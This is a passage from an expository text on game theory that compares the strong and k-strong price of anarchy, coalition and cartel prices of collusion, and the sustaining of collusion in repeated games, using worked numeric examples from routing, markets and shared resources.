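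A looser test for deviations requires only that the group's total payoff rise, assuming members can compensate one another. More deviations pass this test, so fewer outcomes are stable. If groups of every size can form, only joint optima are stable, because all the players together could raise their total by leaving any other outcome. de Jong and Uetz (2017) use this test in *The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* and call outcomes that are stable against groups of up to k players k-collusion equilibria.

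### A guarantee for strong equilibria

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) gives a general way to bound how far welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, falls below the optimum at a strong equilibrium. The method works even when coalition members cannot pay one another.

1. Imagine that all n players move from s to s* together. Since s is a strong equilibrium, at least one of them does not gain. Call this one player 1.
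2. Now imagine that everyone except player 1 moves. At least one of these players does not gain. Call this one player 2, and continue until every player has a number.
3. Each player i therefore earns at least as much at s as it would if players i to n moved to s* and the others stayed.
4. Call the game (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth if, from any starting outcome s and for any order of the players, the payoffs described in step 3 add up to at least λW(s*) − μW(s).
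5. Adding up step 3 over all players then gives W(s) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s), so W(s*)/W(s) is at most (1 + μ)/λ.

Ordinary smoothness uses the payoff each player would get by switching alone. Here, that payoff also includes the benefit of others switching, which makes the condition easier to meet in games where players need one another.

Bachrach and colleagues applied this to games with two properties: a player who joins never lowers welfare, and each player earns at least what its presence adds to welfare. In step 3, player i's payoff is at least the welfare after players i to n have moved, minus the welfare if player i then dropped out. Welfare is no higher if player i drops out than if it returns to its old action. So the payoff is at least the welfare when players i to n have moved, minus the welfare when only players i + 1 to n have. Summing over all players cancels the intermediate terms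 and leaves W(s*) − W(s). So λ = μ = 1, and the strong price of anarchy is at most 2. The covering game with tasks A and B reaches this bound.

For Nash equilibria, the limit of 2 in valid utility games also required diminishing returns. Without that condition, the ordinary price of anarchy can be as high as n. Suppose n people each use an old tool or a new one. If at least two use the new tool, each of them earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Otherwise the group produces 1 in total and splits it equally. Everyone using the old tool is a Nash equilibrium, because a person who switches alone still earns 1/n. The total at this equilibrium is 1, but it would be n if everyone switched. Any two people can raise their payoffs from 1/n to 1 each by switching together.

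The limit is looser when players earn only part of the value they add. If each earns at least a fraction γ of it, the strong price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/γ. For example, if friends divide their effort among two-person projects and split the proceeds of each equally, γ is 1/2 and the limit is 3. The ordinary price of anarchy has no limit in this case, because two friends with a very valuable project may each put no effort into it if the other puts in none.

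A similar argument covers users who share the cost of network links. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour proved that a strong equilibrium then costs at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n times the optimum, which is 2.93 times for ten users. The same limit holds for the best Nash equilibrium. Bachrach and colleagues later showed that the strong equilibrium bound is a case of coalitional smoothness.

### How the guarantee improves with group size

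These limits assume that groups of any size can form. We can see how much each increase in k helps in a set packing game, where players pick sets of items and no two players can have the same item. For example, car owners on a car-sharing portal pick rental requests from a list to fit their car's schedule. Welfare is the total value of the accepted requests. For Nash equilibria, the price of anarchy is 2.

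Suppose groups of up to k players can form, and a group changes its choices whenever doing so raises its members' total payoff. The optimum is worth F + R + M, where F is the value of its items that nobody holds at the equilibrium, R the value of those held by the same player as in the optimum, and M the value of those held by a different player.

A group could give its members the items they hold in the optimum, as long as these items are free or already within the group. At the equilibrium this does not raise the group's total. Now average over all groups of k players. Among the groups that include the player who should have an item, a fraction (k−1)/(n−1) also include the player who has it now. Each player appears in the same number of groups, so the average gives

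W ≥ F + R + M(k−1)/(n−1).

The optimum therefore exceeds W by at most M(n−k)/(n−1). The items in M are part of what the players hold at the equilibrium, so M is at most W, and

optimum/W ≤ 1 + (n−k)/(n−1).

de Jong and Uetz proved that some games reach this limit exactly. They also allowed for players who overlook improvements of up to a factor α, which replaces the 1 in the formula with α.

*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question for engineered agents, such as robots that divide up tasks. Every agent's goal is the total welfare, so a move that raises the total benefits every member of the group, and the two tests for deviations give the same result. The paper's linear program finds the exact worst case for groups of up to k agents. It sorts tasks in the same way as the program for individual players, which gives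 1,770 combinations for 20 agents.

Since checking every possible group separately would take far too many conditions, the program requires only that groups of each size gain nothing on average, which gives k conditions. Averaging does not change the worst-case result, because the agents can fill the roles in a game in every possible order, and all groups of the same size then face the same change in welfare.

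In covering games with 20 agents, the equilibrium guarantees half of the optimum when agents act alone and all of it when all 20 can cooperate. For group sizes in between, the program has the same solution as the set packing formula.

| Largest group, out of 20 players | Worst-case ratio | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 66% |
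| 15 | 1.26 | 79% |
| 18 | 1.11 | 90% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

How close players come to the joint optimum depends on the share of them that can cooperate. Groups of ten lower the ratio to 1.53 among 20 players but only to 1.99 among 1,000.

A game with three agents and nine tasks worth 1 each shows why small groups help so little. At the equilibrium, each agent does two tasks, for a total of 6. In the optimum, each agent takes over one task from each of the others and does a new task that only it can do, so they complete all nine. If one agent switches to its optimal tasks alone, it abandons two tasks, duplicates two that the others are still doing and completes one new one, so the total falls to 5. If two agents switch, they take over one task from each other and complete two new ones, but nobody does the two tasks that the third agent should have taken over, so the total stays at 6. Only all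 three together can reach 9, because any smaller group abandons tasks that outsiders would need to take over.

If all players in a set packing game have the same options and choose one after another, each anticipating the later choices, the ratio is at most 1.58. Cooperation in groups that contain 40 percent of the players gives about the same guarantee.

Players who share a goal still need to coordinate. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, studied congestion games with linear costs, where the price of anarchy is 2.5 for selfish players. If each player tries to minimise the total cost but still acts alone, the price of anarchy rises to 3. Even the best objective a designer could give players acting alone lowers it only to about 2.01.

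A variation on the three-player game with ratio 5/2 reaches a ratio of 3 when the players are altruistic. Each h costs each of its users twice its number of users, and each g costs each of its users its number of users. If all players take the three-resource option, each has a cost of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27. If all take the two-resource option, the total is 9. A player who switched alone would lower its own cost to 8 but raise the others' costs by 1 in total. A selfish player would switch, but an altruistic one would see no benefit because the total would stay at 27. If two altruistic players switch together, however, the total drops to 21, and the third then gains by following them. For linear costs and the other cost types Ferguson and colleagues examined, the worst case improves as the group size k grows.

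### What larger groups cost to run

A single agent with ten possible actions has ten options to compare, while a group of five such agents has 100,000 joint actions to compare. A population of 25 agents contains 53,130 groups of five. If every group takes one turn, the agents must evaluate about 5.3 billion joint actions, compared with 250 actions if each agent takes one turn alone.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, worked out how long such turn-taking can last. Larger groups rule out more outcomes in each round, so they need fewer rounds. If each of n agents has m actions, the total work in the worst case grows as m^n whatever the group size, which is 10^25 for 25 agents with ten actions each. Adding one member to each group multiplies that work by only about 1/(1 − 1/m), or 1.11 for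 ten actions.

Their simulations are more useful for judging what to expect in typical cases. They generated problems with 25 agents, 100 resources and up to ten actions per agent, in which adding agents to a resource helps at first, until they get in each other's way. In each of 100 runs, randomly chosen groups of a fixed size, from one to five agents, took turns improving total welfare. For the same number of turns, larger groups produced higher welfare both during the run and at the end. For the same amount of computation, small groups did just as well up to a moderate level of welfare, but large groups reached the highest levels much more regularly.

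Designers can also raise the worst-case guarantee without enlarging the groups by giving agents an objective that differs from the true welfare. In the classes of games that Ferguson and colleagues examined, this often improved the guarantee significantly for a given group size k.

### When cooperation buys little

In Pigou's network, the drivers who take the slow road at the optimum still need an hour, so they have no reason to agree to it. If ten drivers all take the variable road, the outcome is therefore a strong equilibrium, even though cooperation could cut their total travel time by a quarter.

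Holzman and Law-Yone proved a general version of this. If each player chooses one resource, and a resource becomes less attractive as more players use it, every Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomise is also a strong equilibrium. To see why, suppose a group moves and some resource ends up with more users than before. A member who moved there does no better than by moving there alone, which was not worthwhile. If instead every resource keeps the same number of users, the movers have only swapped places, so they can't all gain. In such games, letting groups of any size cooperate leaves the price of anarchy unchanged unless members can compensate one another.

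The lack of payments also explains a result about building networks. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) studies agents who build links by mutual agreement, with each end paying α times the link's length. An agent's cost is what it pays for links plus its distances to all other agents. If link lengths are arbitrary, the worst strong equilibrium costs at least α + 1 times the optimum, even though groups of any size can form. When only pairs can agree on new links, the ratio is at most 2(α + 1), so allowing larger groups can at best halve the worst-case ratio.

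In their example, all agents except one are connected by links of length zero. One of them has a link of length α + 1 to the remote agent, although each of the others could build one of length 1. An agent who builds the short link pays α and cuts its distance to the remote agent from α + 1 to 1, so it gains nothing and refuses. Nobody else can build a short link without one of these agents. The remote agent would save a great deal and could easily pay for the link, but the rules do not allow this.

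This example is impossible if the lengths are distances on a map, because agents in the same place would be equally far from the remote one. Larger cooperating groups help with such lengths. If α is at most the number of agents, the worst ratio grows in proportion to α when pairs agree on links, but only in proportion to √α when groups of any size can form. In an older version of the game, where all links have the same length and one agent can build and pay for a link alone, Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2008) proved that the strong price of anarchy is at most 2.

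Some games need a large group because the plan fails if one member is missing. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) models households that buy surplus electricity, store it in batteries and sell it later at prices known in advance. Welfare is the amount of energy that reaches a consumer. Suppose one unit of surplus is available at the first of T time steps, and a consumer at the other end of the grid needs it at the last. Between them is a chain of T − 1 households, and the grid can pass energy from each household to the next only at a particular step. Every household must therefore store the unit for one step. If any of them does not, the energy never arrives, and the others cannot profit from charging.

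No group of up to T − 2 households can gain by deviating from the outcome in which nobody does anything, so the ratio is infinite whatever the prices. With 24 hourly steps, even groups of 22 households do not guarantee any fraction of the joint optimum. If groups of T − 1 can form and prices rise over time, the ratio is at most T. Any unused route from a surplus to a consumer passes through at most T − 1 batteries, so a group of that size would already be using it. Any further improvement must therefore reduce what some battery is already storing. Each unit that arrives has used at most T − 1 batteries, so the energy that could still be added is at most T − 1 times what already arrives.

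The necessary group size depends on the number of time steps, so in a large grid it could be a small share of the households, but in the chain every household must cooperate.

Cooperation cannot remove the rest of the loss. For example, if surplus and demand alternate over 24 steps, the only battery in a game could deliver 12 units by charging and discharging in turn. But if prices rise over time, its owner earns more by buying one unit at the start and selling it at the end, which delivers only one unit. The owner has no other player to cooperate with, and the loss falls on consumers outside the game.

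### When no outcome is stable

The main objection to strong equilibrium is that many games do not have one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players gain by leaving its only Nash equilibrium together. The shared-resource game has none either, because two users who cut back together gain as long as the others do not react. In every outcome, some single user or pair can gain by deviating, so the k-strong price of anarchy is undefined for every k above 1.

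Maximising the total does not guarantee stability either. In one game, each player in a network picks one of several colours and earns 1 for every neighbour with a different colour. With two colours, every optimal outcome is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group can switch together so that all its members gain. Researchers conjectured that this holds for any number of colours, and proved that optimal outcomes are stable against groups of up to five players, and later up to seven. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) disproves the conjecture with counterexamples for every number of colours from three upwards. In these networks, a large enough group can gain by leaving the optimum together, at the expense of the other players.

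Even finding out whether a strong equilibrium exists can be hard. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by Rahn and Schäfer that this problem is NP-complete for a class of coordination games on networks, even when groups are limited to a fixed small size. This means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

One response is to consider only games where a stable outcome must exist. If all agents share one goal, no group can gain by deviating from the joint optimum, because no other outcome serves that goal better. Ferguson and colleagues rely on this. Assuming a shared goal is reasonable for robots whose designer chooses their goals, but not for fishing boats whose owners each want to catch more.

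Another reply is to accept outcomes that groups can improve on only by a limited amount. Strong equilibria need not exist when players share the costs of opening facilities, but *On Pure and (approximate) Strong Equilibria of Facility Location Games* (2008) proves that there is always an outcome in which no group can cut every member's cost by more than a factor of 2.72. For games in which players benefit from coordinating with others, *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014) gives a fast method for finding an outcome with good welfare in which no group can more than double every member's payoff. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (2009) shows that the limit on a group's gain can be as small as one likes in games where a player's cost is that of its most congested resource. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral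 Deviation* avoids choosing a limit and instead minimises the largest average gain available to any group. This outcome is always well defined, but computing it is NP-hard.

An approximately stable outcome can still be far from the joint optimum. In the shared-resource game, if a group of s users leaves the equilibrium together and the others do not react, each member's payoff can rise by a factor of at most (s+1)²/(4s). For a pair, this is a gain of at most 12.5 percent, regardless of the number of other users. If users ignored gains of that size, no pair would leave the equilibrium, even though with 100 users its total payoff is only 4 percent of the optimum.

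Bachrach and colleagues studied how well players do on average while groups keep forming, without requiring a stable outcome. At each step, a random group forms, with small groups more likely than large ones, and picks the actions that maximise its members' total payoff. If payoffs are never negative, average welfare in the long run is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum, divided by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For games in which players earn at least what they add to total welfare and never lower it by joining, the bound is 17 percent of the optimum with ten players and 10 percent with a hundred. The shared-resource game is not in this class, because one more boat on a crowded lake can reduce the total catch.

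Strong equilibrium also doesn't account for outsiders' reactions or for members cheating on each other. As in the merger paradox, a pair that cuts back and keeps acting as one player can end up worse off than before once the other users take more. Coalition-proof equilibrium, a weaker concept from 1987, addresses only the cheating. It counts a group's move only if no smaller group within it would then want to deviate. In the shared-resource game with two users, the Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof because any agreement to cut back gives at least one user a reason to break it. The ratio is therefore 9/8, the same as without cooperation.

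## How do the collusion ratios relate to the price of anarchy?

Fixed coalitions, full cartels and groups that cooperate for a single move each have their own ratio. Like the price of anarchy, each ratio divides the welfare of one outcome by the welfare of another. The ratios in the table are all in terms of welfare; for games with costs, the numerator and denominator swap.

| Ratio | Welfare at ... ÷ welfare at ... | Who colludes | Whose welfare counts | Above 1 | Below 1 |
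|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | Optimum ÷ worst Nash equilibrium | Nobody | Usually the players | The equilibrium falls short of the optimum | Impossible |
| k-strong price of anarchy | Optimum ÷ worst k-strong equilibrium | Any group of up to k players, for one move | Usually the players | Some outcome that no such group would leave falls short of the optimum | Impossible |
| Price of anarchy with coalitions | Optimum ÷ worst equilibrium among coalitions | Fixed coalitions | Usually the players | A loss remains after coalitions form | Impossible |
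| Coalition price of collusion | Worst equilibrium before coalitions ÷ worst equilibrium after | Fixed coalitions | All players, colluding or not | Collusion lowers welfare | Collusion raises welfare |
| Cartel price of collusion | Nash equilibrium ÷ full collusion | All firms | Firms and customers | Collusion lowers welfare | Collusion raises welfare |

The two prices of collusion have separate origins, but both divide welfare before collusion by welfare after it. Zai and Berry's cartel ratio is the coalition ratio for a coalition of all the firms, with the customers' welfare added. If the customers' welfare is left out, a coalition of everyone reaches the optimum by definition, as Andelman and colleagues point out, so the ratio is 1 divided by the price of anarchy. In Pigou's network, the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the coalition ratio is 3/4.

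Zai and Berry describe their cartel ratio as analogous to the price of anarchy, but the analogy is loose because the ratio does not involve the optimum, so it can fall below 1.

### Every ratio for one game

Suppose three firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − X when total output is X. In equilibrium, each firm sells 1/4. If two firms merge, the merged firm and the outsider each sell 1/3. A cartel of all three sells 1/2 in total.

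| Outcome | Total output | Joint profit | Joint profit plus consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3/4 | 3/16 | 15/32 |
| Two firms merge | 2/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Full cartel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Best possible | 1/2 for profit, 1 for the total | 1/4 | 1/2 |

These numbers give the following ratios.

| Ratio | Counting firms only | Counting firms and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 4/3 | 16/15 |
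| Coalition price of collusion, two firms merge | 27/32 | 135/128 |
| Price of anarchy after the merger | 9/8 | 9/8 |
| Cartel price of collusion | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Optimal welfare ÷ cartel welfare | 1 | 4/3 |
| 2-strong and 3-strong price of anarchy | Undefined | Undefined |

If only the firms count, the merger closes part of the gap to the optimum and the cartel closes all of it. If customers count too, both widen the gap, the cartel more than the merger. Joint profit is highest when total output X is 1/2 and falls short of its maximum by (X − 1/2)². Welfare including customers is highest when X is 1 and falls short by (1 − X)²/2. Collusion reduces output from its equilibrium level of 3/4, which brings it closer to 1/2 and takes it further from 1.

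The firms-only column gives the full effect for three boats on a lake, because no customers gain from their overfishing. Three companies in a market do have customers, so the full effect is in the column that counts them too.

### Multiplying the ratios

On a single game with one equilibrium, the price of anarchy times the cartel price of collusion equals optimal welfare divided by cartel welfare:

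(optimum ÷ equilibrium) × (equilibrium ÷ cartel) = optimum ÷ cartel.

The equilibrium welfare cancels. For the three firms and their customers, 16/15 × 5/4 = 4/3.

The right-hand side is never below 1, so the cartel price of collusion is at least 1 divided by the price of anarchy. Collusion can therefore raise welfare by at most a factor equal to the price of anarchy. On the radio band with a bandwidth of 1, the price of anarchy is 4/3, so no cartel could raise welfare by more than a third, and firms that all charge 1/2 raise it by a quarter. In the three-firm market, the equilibrium is so close to the optimum that perfect coordination could raise welfare by only a fifteenth, and the cartel lowers it by a fifth.

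If there are several equilibria, both ratios must use the same one. When two firms on the radio band must choose from a coarse list of prices, 0.05 and 0.15 are both equilibrium prices. Suppose the cartel charges 0.45. If we measure the price of anarchy from 0.05, the worse equilibrium, and the cartel ratio from 0.15, the product is 1.16, although the optimum is only 1.03 times as good as the cartel.

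The coalition price of collusion has a similar relation to the price of anarchy. For a game with costs,

(cost after coalitions ÷ cost before) × (cost before ÷ optimal cost) = cost after coalitions ÷ optimal cost.

Both ratios on the left use the worst equilibrium before collusion, so that equilibrium's cost cancels even if there are several equilibria. With two equal coalitions in Pigou's network, the price of collusion is 7/9 and the price of anarchy is 4/3, so the cost after collusion is 7/9 × 4/3 = 28/27, or about 1.04, times the optimum. In the three-driver game, where collusion raised the total from 16 minutes to 18, the optimum is 15 minutes. The price of anarchy is 16/15 and the price of collusion is 9/8, so the cost after collusion is 6/5 of the optimum.

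Bhaskar and colleagues apply the same relation to whole classes of games. If, in every game of a class, the price of anarchy for individual drivers is at most α and the coalition price of collusion is at most β, then the cost after coalitions form is at most αβ times the optimum. On series-parallel networks with a single origin and destination, β is 1 for convex costs, so every known upper bound on the price of anarchy for individual drivers also applies to coalitions there, including 4/3 for costs of the form az + b.

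But for a class of games, the product is only an upper bound, because the two worst cases may come from different games. For example, a class might contain two games, each played by two equal coalitions. One is Pigou's network, with a price of anarchy of 4/3 and a price of collusion of 7/9. The other is a single road that everyone must use, where both ratios are 1. The largest price of anarchy is 4/3 and the largest price of collusion is 1, so the product is 4/3. Yet after coalitions form, total travel time in each game is at most 1.04 times its optimum.

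The product can be a loose limit. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that on series-parallel networks, the cost with k players is at most k times the optimum. With two players and travel times that are polynomials of degree 10, the cost is therefore at most twice the optimum, while the product only gives a limit of about 3.5 times.

*Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* notes that for a specific network, the price of collusion is the price of anarchy with coalitions divided by the price of anarchy without them. This division doesn't work for the worst-case ratios of a class of games. Suppose a class contains two games, and coalitions reduce the ratio of cost to optimum from 2 to 1 in the first and raise it from 1 to 2 in the second. The worst ratio is 2 both with and without coalitions, so dividing gives 1, although collusion doubles the cost in the second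 game.

The factors must also use the same outcome before collusion. In Huang's example with three parallel roads, the merger has a price of collusion just above 1 measured against the separate companies, and about 0.92 measured against individual drivers, the baseline that Bhaskar and colleagues use. Multiplying Huang's ratio by the 4/3 limit for individual drivers would not give a valid bound, because separate companies can have a higher price of anarchy than individual drivers. Huang left open whether coalitions can ever produce a worse outcome than individual drivers on a network with a single origin and destination.

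### Why the strong price of anarchy never exceeds the ordinary one

Every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so when a strong equilibrium exists, the strong price of anarchy is at most the price of anarchy.

The coalition price of collusion has no such guarantee, because fixed coalitions change the game, and the resulting equilibria, unlike strong equilibria, need not be equilibria of the original game. For example, after two of the three firms merge, each half of the merged firm sells 1/6 and the outsider sells 1/3. In the original game, a firm selling 1/6 would earn more by selling 1/4 instead.

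The two ratios differ in the three-driver game. Before collusion, drivers 1 and 2 both take road A and need 5 minutes each. A joint move would put one of them on road B for 8 minutes, so that driver refuses. No other group can improve every member's time either, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium. The strong price of anarchy is 16/15, the same as the ordinary price of anarchy. When the two drivers merge into a coalition that minimizes only their combined time, the cost rises to 6/5 of the optimum.

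The strong price of anarchy can be far lower than the ordinary one. Andelman and colleagues studied jobs that each choose a machine, with the load on the busiest machine as the social cost. In one example with five jobs and five machines, each job takes 0.01 hours on its own machine and 1 hour on any other. If every job is on the next job's machine, each takes an hour. No job gains by moving alone to its own machine, because it would have to share it and wait 1.01 hours. A group of up to four jobs can't all gain either, because at least one of them would have to share its own machine with a job that stayed. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 100 when groups of up to four can move together, but 1 when all five can.

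As larger groups cooperate, the worst equilibrium can't get worse, but the best one can. Suppose the three firms are boats on a lake, and the return per unit of use, 1 − X, can't fall below zero. If each boat takes 1, the return is zero. A pair that cuts back still earns nothing, because the third boat's use alone keeps the return at zero, so this is a 2-strong equilibrium. The better Nash equilibrium, at which each boat takes 1/4, is not 2-strong, because a pair gains by cutting back. Allowing pairs to cooperate therefore rules out an equilibrium with a total payoff of 3/16 and leaves only equilibria with a total payoff of zero. Andelman and colleagues note that the ratio for the best strong equilibrium can be higher than the price of stability, which uses the best Nash equilibrium.

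If the return can go negative, as in the three-firm market, the only possible strong equilibrium is the unique Nash equilibrium, where each firm earns 1/16. If all three firms cut their output from 1/4 to 1/6, each earns 1/12. If only two cut back, to 3/16 each, each of them earns 9/128, which is still more than 1/16. Groups of two and of three can therefore both gain by deviating together, so the equilibrium is not strong and the ratio is undefined. Letting the firms compensate one another does not help. Only the joint optimum could then be stable, as Bachrach and colleagues observe, but if the firms split the cartel's output evenly, any one of them could raise its profit from 1/12 to 1/9 by doubling its output to 1/3.

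### Mistakes in reading the ratios

Ratios that count different people are easy to confuse. In the three-firm market, 4/3 is the price of anarchy when only the firms count, so it measures what they gain by colluding. It is also the ratio of optimal welfare to cartel welfare when customers count too. Ending the cartel would close only part of the gap between the cartel and the optimum, because returning to the equilibrium raises welfare by a factor of 5/4. Multiplying the firms' price of anarchy, 4/3, by the cartel's price of collusion for everyone, 5/4, gives 5/3, which does not describe any pair of outcomes in this market.

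Inverted conventions cause similar errors. Zhang and colleagues divide equilibrium welfare by optimal welfare, as do Tsitsiklis and Xu, so their efficiency ratios are below 1 when there is a loss. In Tsitsiklis and Xu's ten-firm example, efficiency is 56/81 at the equilibrium and 3/4 under the cartel. Dividing optimal welfare by equilibrium welfare instead gives a price of anarchy of 81/56, or 1.45. The cartel price of collusion is 56/81 ÷ 3/4, or 0.92, so the cartel raises welfare. Reading 56/81 as the price of anarchy and multiplying it by 0.92 would give 0.64, which would wrongly imply that the cartel is better than the optimum. Both conventions can occur in the same paper. Bachrach and colleagues state that the strong price of anarchy is at most 2 for one class of games, but their general bound, λ/(1 + μ), is 1/2 for that class.

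Zhang and colleagues also define a ratio of outputs, which can differ from the ratio of welfare. At the three-firm equilibrium, output is 3/4 of the optimum but welfare is 15/16 of it, because the missing units are the ones customers value least.

You can't predict the outcome in a particular network from a worst-case bound. For costs of the form az + b, Harks gives a higher bound for coalitions than for individual drivers, yet coalitions shorten the average trip in Pigou's network.

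*On the Inefficiency of Atomic Routing Games over Parallel Links* examines how special the worst cases are when users who each control a noticeable amount of traffic share parallel links. For the cost functions it considers, selfish routing is most inefficient when all users have equal demand and the total is just enough for them to start using the expensive links. Its partial results on network design suggest that the worst networks are also highly asymmetric, and it concludes that the price of anarchy is probably too pessimistic a measure for such games. A bound for a class of networks can rule out a large loss, but estimating the actual loss requires the costs and traffic of the specific network.

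## Can the joint optimum be sustained without a binding agreement?

In a single round of the shared-resource game, the joint optimum is not an equilibrium, so only a contract or the users' good faith can hold them to it. With b = 15 and two users who each take 3.75, either can earn 31.64 instead of 28.125 by taking more. The gain from deviating grows with the number of users. When n users split the optimal total equally, a single user who switches to its best response multiplies its payoff by (n+1)²/(4n), which is also the price of anarchy. With ten users, that roughly triples the deviator's payoff, from 5.6 to 17.0.

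Boats on a lake, however, meet again next season, and the others can then respond to whatever a cheat did in this one.

### Punishing a user who takes more

The simplest response is a strategy called grim trigger. Each user takes its share of the optimum as long as everyone has always done so. After any deviation, all users take the one-shot equilibrium amount in every later round.

Whether this deters cheating depends on how much the users care about the future, which is measured by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. δ can also represent the probability that the game continues to another round.

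Let P be the price of anarchy and e a user's payoff at the one-shot equilibrium. A user who shares the optimum earns Pe per round. Cheating multiplies that by P again, so a cheat earns P²e once and then e in every later round. The gain is P(P − 1)e now, and the loss is (P − 1)e in each later round. All later rounds together count as much as δ + δ² + ... = δ/(1 − δ) rounds today, so cheating does not pay if

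δ/(1 − δ) ≥ P.

Putting in P = (n+1)²/(4n) and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (n+1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

If δ is the probability of another round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ). The users can therefore sustain the joint optimum if they expect at least P more rounds.

| Users | Price of anarchy, and further rounds needed | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
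| 5 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 0.96 |

Larger groups gain more from colluding but need more patience to sustain it. If a round is a year and the users could earn 5 percent interest elsewhere, δ is about 0.952, which is more than enough to sustain collusion among ten boats but slightly too low for a hundred.

The threat is credible because taking the equilibrium amount is a best response when everyone else does the same. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if its threats would still be worth carrying out after any sequence of events.

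Less patient users can still do better than the one-shot equilibrium. Two users with δ = 0.3 cannot sustain 3.75 each, but they can sustain 4.31. Each then earns 27.5 instead of 25, an increase equal to 80 percent of the possible gain. Near the equilibrium, the benefit of a small joint cutback is proportional to its size, while the gain from cheating is proportional to the square of its size, so users can always sustain a small enough cutback.

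Under grim trigger, the punishment for cheating hurts everyone, so once somebody has cheated, all the users would gain by agreeing to abandon it. A user who expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating. Shorter punishments reduce this problem and are enough to deter patient users. With δ = 0.9, two rounds of equilibrium play are enough to deter either of two users, and four rounds are enough to deter any of ten.

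### What the folk theorem does to the comparison

Grim trigger makes the joint optimum an equilibrium of the repeated game, but many other patterns of play are equilibria too, including playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round. Game theorists knew the general result, called the folk theorem, in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Under this theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that they could produce together, provided it gives each player more than the lowest payoff to which the others could hold it. Friedman proved a version in 1971 for payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium, using credible grim-trigger threats.

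On the lake, the others can hold any user to zero by taking a combined 15, so outcomes far worse than the one-shot equilibrium can also persist. Suppose two users each take 7 every round and earn 7. Either could earn 16 in one round by switching to its best response of 4. But if it expects the other to respond by taking 15 in every later round, leaving it nothing, it will not switch as long as δ is at least 9/16. The joint payoff is then 14, about a quarter of the optimum. Taking 15 also lowers the payoff of the user who does it, so this threat is not credible, but more elaborate strategies make such punishments credible by rewarding the users who carry them out.

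In the one-shot game with two users, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 9/8. In the repeated game, the price of stability drops to 1 once δ reaches 0.53, while the price of anarchy grows without limit as the users become more patient. Repetition therefore allows good outcomes but does not make them likely. Comparing collusion with Nash equilibrium also now means comparing two equilibria of the same repeated game.

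The smoothness bounds from one-shot games do not cover all these equilibria. Their proofs require that no player would gain, on average, by switching to a fixed action while the others carry on unchanged. In a repeated game, a player may pass up such a gain every round because it expects the others to retaliate. Costs in a linear congestion game can therefore stay above 5/2 times the optimum indefinitely, which is impossible under a single-round Nash equilibrium or no-regret play.

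### Known endings and hidden cheating

All this assumes that the users never know which round is the last. If they do, nobody can punish cheating in that round, so everyone plays the one-shot equilibrium in it. The users know this in the round before, so the threat of punishment in the last round can't deter them from cheating, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The only subgame-perfect outcome of the basic game is then the one-shot equilibrium in every round, however many rounds there are.

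The argument breaks down if the single round has more than one equilibrium. In the version of the lake where payoffs cannot fall below zero, it is also an equilibrium for both users to take 15 and earn nothing. The users can agree to play the equilibrium that pays 25 each in the last round if nobody has cheated, and the one that pays nothing otherwise. In the second-to-last round, a user who cooperates earns 28.125 and then 25, while a user who cheats earns 31.64 and then nothing. Cooperation then holds in every round except the last. The zero-payoff equilibrium makes the price of anarchy of a single round infinite, but it also gives the users a threat that works when the number of rounds is fixed.

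Users may also be unable to see who took what. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in 1984 for firms that observe only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. In their model, whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the firms return to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds and then resume colluding. Nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to carry out these price wars because cheating would be profitable if they excused every low price.

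For example, suppose b = 15, δ = 0.9, and two users each see only whether a season was good or bad. If both keep to 3.75, bad weather spoils one season in ten. If one cheats, the chance of a bad season rises to 60 percent. The shortest punishment that deters cheating is four seasons of equilibrium play after each bad season. The users then alternate between collusion, which lasts ten seasons on average, and four seasons of punishment, even though neither cheats. Each averages 27.2 per season, compared with 28.125 if cheating were visible, so false alarms remove nearly 30 percent of the gain from colluding. The users may prefer to aim for a total somewhat above the joint optimum, which reduces the temptation to cheat and so requires less punishment.

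### Unequal users and side payments

Patience is not enough if the joint optimum leaves one user worse off than the equilibrium. Suppose one user values the first unit at 10 and the other at 8. They earn 16 and 4 at the equilibrium, but 25 and 0 at the joint optimum, where the lower-value user has to stay off the lake. The threat of returning to the equilibrium cannot keep the lower-value user in this arrangement, because that user prefers the equilibrium.

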